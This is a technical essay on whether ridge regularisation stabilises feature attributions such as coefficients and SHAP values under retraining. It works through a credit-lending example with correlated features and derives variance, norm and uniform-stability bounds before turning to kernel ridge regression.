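# Ridge regularisation and the stability of feature attributions

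## Ridge regression, feature attributions and kinds of stability

Ridge regression fits a predictive model while keeping its coefficients small by penalising their squares. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proposed it in 1970 for data with highly correlated input variables, or features, for which ordinary least squares produces coefficients that vary widely from one sample to the next. The penalty is also called L2 regularisation, Tikhonov regularisation and, for neural networks, weight decay. It makes a model's predictions more stable when the training data change. Many users also want an explanation of each prediction, usually as feature attributions, which are numbers given to the features for their part in the result. Whether the penalty also limits how much those attributions change is a separate question.

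Stable feature attributions matter in lending, because a United States lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice must include every factor that was a principal reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes how a lender can find the leading reason by comparing the refused applicant with applicants who passed, dividing the gap in score among groups of features, and picking the group with the largest share.

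Suppose a lender's risk score uses two features, debt relative to income and the share of the credit limit in use, both measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. One applicant is one standard deviation above average on each. The first model has a coefficient of 0.50 on debt and 0.40 on credit use, so the applicant's risk score is 0.90 and the lender gives debt as the main reason for refusal. The lender then retrains the model on a slightly different set of past loans, and the coefficients change to 0.41 and 0.48. The applicant's score is now 0.89 and the lender still refuses the loan, but the main reason is now credit use.

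Real credit models show a milder version of this. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well, with a probability of 0.774 to 0.781 of ranking a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. Credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of the 100 models. But one mid-ranked feature, an indicator for revolving credit in August 2005, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79. These ranks are for the whole dataset, so they don't measure how often an individual applicant's top reason would have changed. Lin and Wang also didn't vary a ridge penalty, so their study doesn't test whether ridge makes the rankings more stable.

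### The ridge objective

Let X be a table with one row for each of n training examples and one column for each feature, let y hold the outcomes, and let w hold the coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the w that minimises the squared error ‖y − Xw‖². Ridge regression minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ is the total penalty. At λ = 0 the method reduces to ordinary least squares. As λ grows without limit, every coefficient goes to zero. The intercept, the model's constant term, stays outside the penalty.

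The minimum has an exact formula, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix. The matrix XᵀX describes how the features vary together. When two features nearly duplicate each other, one eigenvalue of XᵀX is close to zero (the eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along particular directions). Inverting the matrix then turns small changes in the data into large changes in w. The penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, so none is below λ and a unique solution exists even when there are more features than examples.

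Ridge regression introduces shrinkage bias, a systematic pull away from the true coefficients. If the data follow a linear model with zero-mean noise, then along a direction where XᵀX has eigenvalue d², the ridge estimate averages d²/(d² + λ) times the true value. The estimate therefore shrinks most in directions where the data vary least. Raising λ lowers the variance of the estimate and raises its bias.

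Machine learning papers often instead minimise the average loss per example plus (α/2)‖w‖². With the loss ½(y − w·x)², the two forms are equivalent when α = λ/n. The conversion matters when datasets differ in size, because λ = 100 corresponds to α = 0.1 with 1,000 examples but 0.001 with 100,000.

Analysts usually standardise the features first, giving each a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The penalty treats all coefficients alike, but a coefficient's size depends on its feature's units. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, for example, divides its coefficient by a thousand and the squared coefficient by a million, which would almost remove the penalty on income. Standardising prevents this and makes coefficients easier to compare as measures of importance. If the outcome also has mean zero, the model needs no intercept.

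### From a fitted model to attributions

The simplest attribution is the coefficient itself. The input gradient is closely related and measures the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes, taken at a particular input. In a linear model the gradient is w everywhere, while in a neural network it varies from input to input.

Shapley values, which the software family SHAP computes or approximates, come from game theory. Take a feature, add it to some set of the other features, and record how much the expected output changes. The Shapley value is a weighted average of that change over every possible set. For a linear model with independent features the calculation collapses, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves. Adding feature i changes the expected output by the same amount whichever features are already present, so the average is just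 that amount:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ)

This is linear SHAP. In the lender's first model it gives the applicant 0.50 for debt and 0.40 for credit use.

Correlation between features complicates the formula, because a feature absent from the set can be filled in two ways. Interventional Shapley values draw the missing value without regard to the features that are present, while observational ones draw it from cases with similar values for those features. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that the linear formula requires independent features only in the observational version. The choice between the two interacts with the penalty used in fitting. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), interventional values recovered more of the true features from a model that spread credit among correlated features than from a sparse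 one, in which many coefficients are zero.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works on any model. It makes perturbed copies of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and it commonly has its own ridge penalty.

All of these except the plain coefficients describe one prediction at a time. To get a global importance ranking, analysts sort the features by their average absolute attribution over many inputs.

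Two models can look stable under one attribution method and unstable under another. If an applicant's debt is exactly average, linear SHAP gives debt zero both before and after retraining, however much the coefficient changes, as long as the average stays the same. The input gradient, however, changes by as much as the coefficient does. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a claim of stability means little unless it names the attribution method.

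### New data, new seeds and perturbed inputs

An explanation can change because the training data changed. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measured this by splitting a dataset into parts, training a network with each part left out in turn, and comparing explanations for the same image across networks. In each comparison, one network had trained on the image and the other had not. Explanations should sometimes change with new data. For example, credit models that a lender retrains each year should respond when borrowers' behaviour shifts, and *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) separates such adaptation from changes caused by noise.

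A new random seed can also change an explanation when the data stay fixed. The seed can affect training, through a network's starting weights or the order of its examples, or the explanation method, through sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the two separately. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement between explanations on small datasets, such as one of 392 diabetes records, while rerunning the explainer caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 records each. Ridge regression solved by its exact formula has no training seed, and linear SHAP needs no sampling, so when the two are used together only new data can change the attributions. For neural networks, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work in which SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path to the input,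 were volatile when researchers retrained the same architecture with new seeds.

A third kind of change perturbs the input and keeps the model fixed. Much of the literature uses "stability" for this case. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) starts from an established measure, the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Fel and colleagues warn that their own notion, which concerns retraining, is unrelated.

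Bounds on how much a gradient changes when the input is perturbed do not limit how much it changes when the model is retrained. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) considers one-layer models of the form H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. The input gradient is H′(w·x)w, and between two inputs x and x′ it can change by at most sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖, where sup|H″| is the greatest curvature of H. A ridge penalty shrinks ‖w‖ and so tightens this bound. But if H is a straight line, its curvature is zero, so the bound is zero for every w. This is the case for both of the lender's models, since each model's gradient is the same at every input. The gradients still differ between the two models, and the bound has no term for that difference. The applicant's data did not change either, so the question is whether ridge regression keeps attributions stable when the model is retrained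 on new data or with new seeds.

### Stable outputs, stable coefficients, stable attributions

A model has prediction stability if its outputs change little on retraining, parameter stability if its coefficient vector changes little, and explanation stability if its attributions change little. In the lender's example, the coefficients changed by −0.09 and +0.08. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both features, these changes nearly cancel, so the score hardly changed. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on debt and one below on credit use, both changes lower the score, which drops from 0.10 to −0.07. If debt and credit use are strongly correlated, few such applicants exist, and predictions would look stable in a test on typical applicants.

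Similar accuracy is weaker evidence of stability than matching predictions, because models with similar accuracy can disagree on individual cases. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models that reached similar accuracy under different random training conditions. Ambiguity, the share of cases for which at least one of these models gives a conflicting prediction, rose to about 50%.

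Theorists have several definitions of prediction stability. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, use an average: the expected change in prediction at a random new point when the training set changes slightly. They list ridge regression among the methods known to be stable by construction. Uniform stability is stricter. It is the largest change in loss, at any point whatever, that can follow from replacing one training example. In the notation of the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), where A(S) is the model that algorithm A produces from training set S, it equals

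sup |loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S′), z)|

The supremum, in effect a maximum, is over all training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and over all points z. It gives full weight to the applicant with high debt and low credit use, even if such people rarely apply, whereas an average would weight them by how often they apply.

Even so, uniform stability concerns loss, not attributions. The coefficient vector w connects the two. For penalised models whose loss has a bounded slope, the textbook bounds the change in loss by first bounding the shift in w by an amount proportional to 1/(αn). A bound on that shift can also give a bound on the change in any attribution that depends smoothly on w.

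### Measuring explanation stability

Euclidean distance, the usual measure in proofs, is the square root of the sum of squared differences between two lists of attributions. Other measures ignore some or all of the magnitudes. Sign agreement is the share of features whose attributions have the same sign in both explanations. Top-k agreement is the share of the k most important features that both explanations have in common. Some papers report the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either top-k list. If two top-three lists share two features, top-k agreement is 0.67 and Jaccard overlap is 0.50. Rank correlation compares the full orderings and ranges from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) applies rank correlation and top-five overlap to all 190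 pairs of twenty replications.

Distance can be misleading when testing a ridge penalty, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients, and smaller attributions lie closer together even if nothing else about them has improved. The table compares the lender's two explanations, first unchanged and then with every attribution halved.

| Measure | Original attributions | All attributions halved |
|---|---|---|
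| Euclidean distance | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Distance relative to the first explanation's length | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sign agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Top-1 agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 |

Halving the attributions halves the distance, but the applicant still gets a different main reason after retraining. Dividing the distance by the length of the first explanation removes the effect of scale. Agarwal and colleagues similarly use percentage changes, because attribution methods produce numbers of very different sizes. Cosine similarity, which *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* uses to compare importance from year to year, depends only on the direction of the two lists, so uniform shrinkage doesn't affect it either. But its value here, 0.98, doesn't show that the top two features have swapped places.

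The same gap appears in real data. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 loan records, Hwang and colleagues compared repeated SHAP runs against randomised reference levels. Almost no pairs of runs exceeded the reference for Euclidean distance, while between 10% and 65% exceeded it for a change in the top three features, depending on the model and sampling method. With one neural network, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. The near-zero figure for distance depends partly on how the researchers set the reference, but the changes in the leading feature do not. A single rank statistic can also hide variation in the ranks of individual features. Lin and Wang report a concordance of 0.9775, where 1 is perfect agreement, across the same 100 rankings in which one feature took 25 different ranks.

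Ridge regression can produce exactly the pattern in the table. If the standardised features are uncorrelated, XᵀX equals n times the identity matrix, and the penalty multiplies every least-squares coefficient by n/(n + λ). Setting λ = n, for example, halves them all. A large enough λ brings the attributions of any two such fits arbitrarily close together without changing the order of the features in either. If the features are correlated, the penalty shrinks some directions more than others and can change the order of the features as well as the scale of their attributions.

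## Ridge regression with two correlated features

The effect of a ridge penalty on explanations is easiest to see when two features nearly duplicate each other. Suppose a lender records each applicant's debt twice, once from the application form and once from a credit bureau. It has data on n = 100 past loans and standardises both features, which have a correlation of 0.99. The outcome y is the loss on each loan minus the average loss. It equals 1.2 times the form's figure, plus 0.8 times the bureau's figure, plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² = 1. The lender can fit the two coefficients by ordinary least squares (λ = 0) or by ridge regression with λ = 10, which means α = 0.1. Neither fit needs an intercept.

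For these data, XᵀX has diagonal entries of 100 and off-diagonal entries of 99. Its eigenvalues are 199, along the direction (1, 1)/√2, in which the two features increase together, and 1, along the direction (1, −1)/√2, in which one increases as the other decreases. The data therefore contain 199 times as much variation along the first direction as along the second.

### The variance ceiling

Putting y = Xw + noise into the ridge formula splits the fitted coefficients ŵ into two terms:

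ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀXw + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(noise)

If the lender refits the model with the same inputs and fresh noise, only the term with the noise changes. Its covariance matrix is σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. All the matrices in this product have the same eigenvectors, so along an eigenvector with eigenvalue d the variance of ŵ is

σ²d/(d + λ)²

At λ = 0 this variance is σ²/d, which is very large when d is small. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, sum these variances over all the eigenvectors and prove that the total always falls as λ rises.

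The formula also puts an upper limit on the variance. Since (d + λ)² − 4dλ = (d − λ)² is never negative, d/(d + λ)² is at most 1/(4λ). The variance along each eigenvector is therefore at most σ²/(4λ), and it reaches that value only when d = λ. A single coefficient's variance is a weighted average of these variances, so it cannot exceed σ²/(4λ) either. This limit does not depend on the true coefficients or on how strongly the features are correlated. In the example it is 1/40 = 0.025.

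| Variance of | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ŵ along (1, 1)/√2 | 1/199 = 0.0050 | 199/209² = 0.0046 |
| ŵ along (1, −1)/√2 | 1 | 1/11² = 0.0083 |
| Each coefficient | 0.50 | 0.0064 |
| Prediction at (1, 1) | 0.0101 | 0.0091 |
| Prediction at (1, −1) | 2.0 | 0.017 |

The penalty divides the variance of each coefficient by 78, reducing the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.08. If the noise is normally distributed, least squares without the penalty gives the bureau's figure a negative coefficient in about 13% of samples, although its true coefficient is 0.8. For an applicant whose two records are both one standard deviation above average, the variance of the prediction was already small, and the penalty reduces it by only 9%.

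### A coefficient is a difference between two predictions

Write f(x₁, x₂) = ŵ₁x₁ + ŵ₂x₂ for the fitted model. The coefficient on the form's figure is

ŵ₁ = f(x₁ + 1, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂)

for any starting point. If both predictions on the right were stable, the coefficient would be stable too. The trouble is that at least one of the two inputs must be unusual. The difference x₁ − x₂ has variance 2 − 2(0.99) = 0.02 and so a standard deviation of 0.14. Raising one record by a full unit while the other stays put changes that difference by seven standard deviations.

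The applicant at (1, −1) is a more extreme case, with debt one standard deviation above average according to the form and one below according to the bureau, a mismatch 14 standard deviations from the norm. Least squares predicts this applicant's loss with a variance of 2.0, about 200 times the variance at (1, 1). Ridge regression reduces it to 0.017. The coefficient ŵ₁ is the average of f(1, 1) and f(1, −1), and the errors in these two predictions are uncorrelated. Its variance under least squares is therefore a quarter of the sum of theirs, (0.0101 + 2.0)/4 = 0.50. Almost all of that variance comes from the prediction at (1, −1), even though such applicants hardly ever appear.

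Correlation between the features makes the coefficients less stable, but a test of predictions on ordinary applicants would miss this because the average prediction variance without regularisation does not change. Averaged over the training inputs, the variance of a prediction is (σ²/n) times the sum of d²/(d + λ)² over the eigenvalues d. At λ = 0 every term in the sum equals 1, so the average is 2/100 = 0.02 whether the two features are unrelated or nearly identical.

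When the weights of a linear model change from ŵ to ŵ′, the largest change in prediction over all inputs of length one is exactly ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖. Worst-case prediction stability over all directions is therefore the same as parameter stability. Predictions look more stable than coefficients only because people judge predictions on typical inputs.

Hoerl and Kennard raised this point on the first page of their paper. They write that an analyst with correlated features might keep the least-squares fit as a black box for prediction, but would then have to warn users not to take partial derivatives, a warning they call "a useless caution in practice". The partial derivatives of a linear model are its coefficients, so the warning applies to input gradients.

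The problem doesn't arise with one feature, because the coefficient compares predictions at two ordinary inputs. *Ordinary Least Squares and Ridge Regression Variance*, a demonstration from the Python library scikit-learn, fits lines to two training points whose positions it shifts at random. The least-squares lines vary widely while the ridge lines stay close together, so ridge stabilises both the slope and the predictions.

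Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, found a similar effect when comparing models fitted with the Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients instead of their squares. The loss of a single Lasso fit was stable, but the difference in loss between two Lasso fits with slightly different penalties was unstable relative to its small size. In their simulations, both the loss and the difference in loss were stable for ridge regression.

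### The norm ceiling

The variance ceiling describes average behaviour under random noise. A second argument limits the coefficients for any outcomes at all. Let s be a singular value of X, which is the square root of an eigenvalue of XᵀX. Ridge regression multiplies the matching component of y by s/(s² + λ). Because (s − √λ)² is never negative, s² + λ is at least 2s√λ, and the multiplier is at most 1/(2√λ). Therefore

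‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖y‖/(2√λ)

A quicker proof gives a bound twice as large. The ridge objective is no larger at the fitted coefficients ŵ than at w = 0, where it equals ‖y‖², so λ‖ŵ‖² ≤ ‖y‖² and ‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖y‖/√λ. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, use this comparison with zero for a broad class of penalised models. Hoerl and Kennard prove that the ridge vector is always shorter than the least-squares vector, but their result gives no fixed bound because the least-squares vector can have any length.

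In the example, ‖y‖² averages 498, of which 398 comes from the two features and 100 from noise. A typical ‖y‖ is therefore 22.3, which limits ‖ŵ‖ to at most 3.5. The average ridge vector has length 1.35. Fits to two completely different datasets, each with ‖y‖ = 22.3, can be at most 7.1 apart.

If the inputs stay the same, the limit is tighter. The ridge estimate is linear in y, so a change from y to y′ moves it by at most ‖y − y′‖/(2√λ). Fresh noise on all 100 loans typically changes y by about 14.1, so the limit is about 2.2.

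*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, October 2026) proves a bound with the same dependence on 1/√λ for the ridge leverage score, xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x for a training input x. This score is how much the prediction for a training example rises when its own outcome rises by one. When the data matrix changes, the score changes by at most 3√3/(8√λ), or about 0.65/√λ, times the operator norm of the change, which is the largest factor by which the change can stretch a vector.

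No smaller constant works, because with one example and one feature the score is x²/(x² + λ), and its steepest slope, at x² = λ/3, equals the constant. Tajfar and Tajfar use the result to study the weights of neural networks, where the score measures how far one feature's vector differs from the others. The result limits the effect of changing the inputs, whereas the variance ceiling limits the effect of new noise in the outcomes.

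### The replacement ceiling

Uniform stability concerns the effect of replacing one training example with any other. Let F(w) be the average loss plus (α/2)‖w‖². Assume that the loss is convex in w and L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving w by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Lr. The penalty makes F strongly convex, so moving a distance r from its minimum raises F by at least αr²/2.

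Now replace one example z by z′. This changes F to F′ and its minimum from ŵ to ŵ′, a distance r away. Strong convexity applies to both objectives:

F(ŵ′) − F(ŵ) ≥ αr²/2

F′(ŵ) − F′(ŵ′) ≥ αr²/2

When these are added, the penalty and the n − 1 examples common to both datasets cancel on the left. What remains is 1/n times the change in loss on z plus the change in loss on z′, each at most Lr. So αr² ≤ 2Lr/n, and

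‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ ≤ 2L/(αn)

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the corresponding result for removing an example, where the bound on the shift is half as large. Replacing an example doubles the bound because it amounts to removing one example and adding another. Their setting also includes nonlinear models built from kernels.

Squared loss does not satisfy the Lipschitz assumption by itself, because the gradient of ½(y − w·x)² with respect to w has length |y − w·x| · ‖x‖, which grows without limit as y does. This affects the coefficients as well as the proof. Adding t to the outcome of an applicant at (1, 1) moves both ridge coefficients by t/209, so a data-entry error that adds 1,000 moves each by 4.8. Larger errors move them further, so no finite bound covers every case.

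Limits on the data solve this. Suppose every outcome lies between −B and B and every input has length at most κ. Then ‖y‖ is at most B√n, and the norm ceiling gives ‖ŵ‖ ≤ B/(2√α). The error y − ŵ·x cannot exceed B + κB/(2√α), so the loss has a finite slope:

L = κB(1 + κ/(2√α))

In the example, B = 6 and κ = 4 would include nearly all of the data. These values give L = 176 and a replacement ceiling of 35.

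Bousquet and Elisseeff also assume bounded targets in their ridge regression example. For outcomes between 0 and B, they conclude that removing one example changes the squared loss at any point by at most 2κ²B²/λ, where λ is the total penalty. They take 2B as the greatest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, which is correct only if all predictions also lie between 0 and B. Ridge regression does not guarantee this. Their own general lemma gives a slope of 2B(1 + κ/√α) instead, which multiplies the bound by (1 + κ/√α)². With κ = 4 and α = 0.1, that factor is 186. The corrected bound still shrinks as 1/n for a fixed α.

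Ridge regression can be stable in practice even when targets are unbounded. Bayle and colleagues simulated it with normally distributed noise, ten uncorrelated features and up to 90,000 training examples. The mean squared change in loss after replacing one training example, with the average over test points removed, fell in proportion to 1/n². This matches a change of order 1/n in the loss itself. Their measure averages over datasets, so rare extreme outcomes have little influence on it.

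### How tight the ceilings are

The table converts each ceiling into a distance between two ridge fits in the example. The variance ceiling becomes a root-mean-square distance of σ√(p/(2λ)), where p = 2 is the number of features.

| Ceiling | What changes | Limit on the distance | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Noise in all 100 outcomes | 0.32 (root mean square) | 0.16 |
| Norm | All 100 examples | 7.1 | 0.16 |
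| Replacement | One example | 35 | 0.016 |

The variance ceiling is within a factor of two of the true value, because it uses the actual size of the noise and averages over it. The replacement ceiling is about 2,000 times too large. Most of the excess comes from L, which allows for prediction errors of up to 44 when typical errors are about 1. The proof also uses only the penalty's curvature of 10 and leaves out the 199 that the data add along (1, 1)/√2.

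With 100 loans, the replacement ceiling doesn't help, because the norm ceiling already keeps any two fits within 19 of each other if outcomes lie between −6 and 6. If α stays fixed at 0.1, increasing the data to 10,000 loans lowers the replacement ceiling to 0.35, while the norm ceiling stays at 19. Since λ = αn, keeping α fixed raises the total penalty λ from 10 to 1,000. If λ stayed at 10, the replacement ceiling would not fall.

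A lender who retrains on a new year of loans replaces many examples at once. Multiplying the one-example limit by the number of replacements gives a valid but loose limit, because the separate shifts point in different directions and partly cancel. In the example, one replacement typically moves the coefficients by 0.016, and 100 replacements move them by 0.16, only ten times as far.

Liang and Barber prove a bound with the same square-root pattern. For bounded inputs and outcomes and a fixed penalty per example, adding m examples to n changes an average ridge prediction by at most order √m/n, if m ≤ n. They also simulated ridge regression with 500 examples and 40 features, and found that summing the effects of one-example changes greatly overstated the effect of larger changes.

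### From coefficients to linear SHAP

For a linear model, the SHAP value of feature i is φᵢ = ŵᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ). If the feature means stay fixed at zero, each ceiling carries over once it is multiplied by the size of the input:

- The variance of φᵢ is at most xᵢ²σ²/(4λ).
- |φᵢ| is at most |xᵢ| · ‖y‖/(2√λ).
- Replacing one example changes φᵢ by at most |xᵢ| · 2L/(αn).

New data usually shift the means as well. If the mean of feature i moves by δ, φᵢ can move by up to an additional |ŵ′ᵢ| · |δ|. The norm ceiling limits |ŵ′ᵢ| and therefore limits this extra term for a given δ. In the example, replacing one loan moves a mean by at most 8/100 if each feature lies between −4 and 4.

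For the applicant at (1, 1), the SHAP values equal the coefficients. Ridge therefore reduces the variance of each from 0.50 to 0.0064, while the variance of their sum, the prediction, falls from 0.0101 to 0.0091. Under least squares, the errors in the two values have a correlation of −0.99. One sample might give SHAP values of 1.9 for the form's figure and 0.1 for the bureau's, and another might give 0.5 and 1.5, with the same predicted loss of 2.0.

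All of this concerns interventional SHAP. Observational SHAP fills in a missing record from the one that is present, and if the features are jointly normal, its expected value is 0.99 times the known one. Working through both orders in which the records can enter gives, for the form's figure at (1, 1),

φ₁ = 0.505ŵ₁ + 0.495ŵ₂

The observational value for this applicant is close to half the prediction, and its variance is 0.0026 under least squares and 0.0023 under ridge regression. It is stable even without a penalty because computing it never evaluates the model at an input where the two records disagree. However, this stability makes the value less meaningful, since the method splits the credit almost evenly whatever the two coefficients are.

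### More features than examples

When there are more features than examples, some directions in feature space do not appear in the data, so least squares has infinitely many solutions. Take a single loan with both records at 1 and an outcome of 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (1, 1) and (11, −9) all predict this outcome exactly, but they give completely different explanations for the prediction.

Ridge regression still has a unique solution. In the one-loan example, both coefficients equal 2/(2 + λ). As λ approaches zero, they approach (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

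Along a direction in which the data do not vary, d = 0, so the variance d/(d + λ)² is also zero. The estimate along that direction is always zero, so its stability comes entirely from the penalty. The data cannot show whether (1, 1) is closer to the truth than (2, 0).

All three upper bounds still hold, since none of the proofs requires more examples than features. Hoerl and Kennard assume that no feature is a linear combination of the others, so their theorems do not cover this case.

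The ridge solution still depends on which inputs are in the sample. If the single loan instead has records of 1 and 0.5, again with an outcome of 2, a very small penalty gives coefficients near (1.6, 0.8). Swapping the two records swaps the coefficients. The norm ceiling limits such changes, but the ceiling grows without bound as λ approaches zero.

### Shrinkage bias and very large penalties

This stability comes with shrinkage bias. On average, ridge regression with λ = 10 multiplies the true coefficient vector by 199/209 = 0.95 along (1, 1)/√2 and by 1/11 = 0.09 along (1, −1)/√2. The sum of the two coefficients therefore averages 1.90 instead of 2.0, and their difference averages 0.036 instead of 0.4. Least squares would give average coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8, while ridge regression gives 0.97 and 0.93. With the same inputs, the penalty divides the least-squares difference by 11 in every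 sample, so it does not make the ranking of the two features any more reliable.

The next table shows the example at increasing penalties. Squared bias and variance are each summed over both coefficients. Adding the two gives the mean squared error, which is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

| λ | Average coefficients | Standard deviation of each | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
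|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20, 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1.10, 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.034 | 0.302 | 0.002 | 0.304 |
| 1,000 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.008 | 1.471 | 0.0001 | 1.471 |

At λ = 10 the mean squared error is a twelfth of its least-squares value. Hoerl and Kennard prove that some positive penalty always gives a lower mean squared error than least squares. As λ increases from 0, the variance falls immediately while the squared bias barely rises at first, so a small penalty reduces the total error. Their proof covers penalties below σ² divided by the largest squared component of the true coefficients along any eigenvector. Here that limit is 0.5, so the proof does not cover λ = 10, although direct calculation shows a large reduction in error there.

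The best penalty in this example is about 8.6, but finding it requires the true coefficients. Columbia Public Health's guide *Ridge Regression* notes that analysts can only estimate the ideal value from the data and have not agreed on the best way to do so. Hoerl and Kennard's approach was to plot the coefficients against the penalty, in what they called a ridge trace, and pick a value at which the coefficients had stabilised.

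A penalty that works well for one set of true coefficients can do badly for another. If only the form's figure matters, so that the true coefficients are 2 and 0, ridge regression with λ = 10 gives 1.04 and 0.86 on average. The standard deviation of each is still 0.08, because the variance does not depend on the true coefficients. The explanation is therefore as stable as before, but it consistently gives almost half the credit to a record with no effect. The mean squared error is 1.67, compared with 1.005 for least squares. In *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, Jensen and Ramirez (2008) argue more generally that a proposed penalty need not improve on least squares, and they trace several errors in later work back to Hoerl and Kennard.

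As λ grows without limit, both coefficients go to zero and the squared bias approaches 1.2² + 0.8² = 2.08, the squared length of the true coefficient vector. In the limit, every applicant gets the same prediction and every SHAP value is zero, so the attributions are perfectly stable under any retraining but contain no information about the loans.

Long before that point, increasing the penalty stops making the coefficients more stable relative to their size. For large λ the estimate is close to Xᵀy/λ, so a larger penalty shrinks the signal and the noise by about the same factor. The standard deviation of the form's coefficient is 59% of its average at λ = 0, 8% at λ = 10 and 5.1% at λ = 100, and this percentage never falls below 5.0%, however large the penalty becomes.

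## Gradients and Shapley values under kernel ridge regression

A nonlinear model can fit richer patterns than a linear one, such as loan losses that stay flat at low debt and climb steeply at high debt, but its gradient varies from one applicant to the next. Kernel ridge regression (KRR) extends the ridge penalty to nonlinear models. It minimises

Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

over a whole space of functions f. A kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are, determines both the space and the norm ‖f‖. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

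k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²))

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and is close to 0 once they are several bandwidths h apart.

The fitted function, f(x) = Σaᵢk(x, xᵢ), is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training example. The coefficients are a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that the average prediction of Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method, is the same function if λ equals the noise variance.

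### The norm of a function

A sum of bumps has squared norm Σaᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i and j. A single bump of height a has norm |a|. Functions that change sharply over short distances have much larger norms, because neighbouring bumps of opposite sign mostly cancel and need very large coefficients. A function that equals 1 at two points a tenth of a bandwidth apart can have a norm as low as 1.0, but one that equals 1 at the first point and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 20. That minimum falls to 2.3 when the points are a full bandwidth apart.

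The same effect appears when we split a function into waves of different frequencies. *Graph-driven features extraction from microarray data* explains that a function has a finite norm under the Gaussian kernel only if its energy at frequency ω falls at least as fast as exp(−h²ω²/2).

The norm comes from a dot product between functions. If f = Σaᵢk(·, xᵢ) and g = Σbⱼk(·, zⱼ), their dot product ⟨f, g⟩ is the sum of aᵢbⱼk(xᵢ, zⱼ) over all i and j. Write k_x for a bump of height 1 centred at x. Then

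⟨f, k_x⟩ = Σaᵢk(xᵢ, x) = f(x)

A prediction is therefore a dot product, as in the linear model w·x, with f in place of w and k_x in place of x. The arguments for linear ridge regression carry over with this substitution, and they become simpler because every k_x has length 1.

### Close predictions with very different gradients

If two linear models without intercepts make close predictions in every direction, their coefficients must be close too. This does not hold for nonlinear models. Take any smooth function f of one feature and compare

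f(x) and f(x) + ε sin(x/ε²)

The two functions differ by at most ε, but the added wave has slope (1/ε)cos(x/ε²), so their slopes differ by up to 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the predictions agree to within 0.01 at every input, while the slopes differ by up to 100. If f has a slope of 0.5 throughout, the slope of the second function ranges from −99.5 to 100.5 and changes sign about every 0.0003 in x. The slopes differ by 64 on average, so the difference is large at typical inputs too.

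Even a tight limit on how much predictions change does not limit how much gradients change unless something else restricts the functions. In kernel ridge regression, the penalty restricts them.

### What the penalty adds

Suppose retraining changes the fitted function by g, and that g has norm δ. The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

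|g(x)| = |⟨g, k_x⟩| ≤ δ

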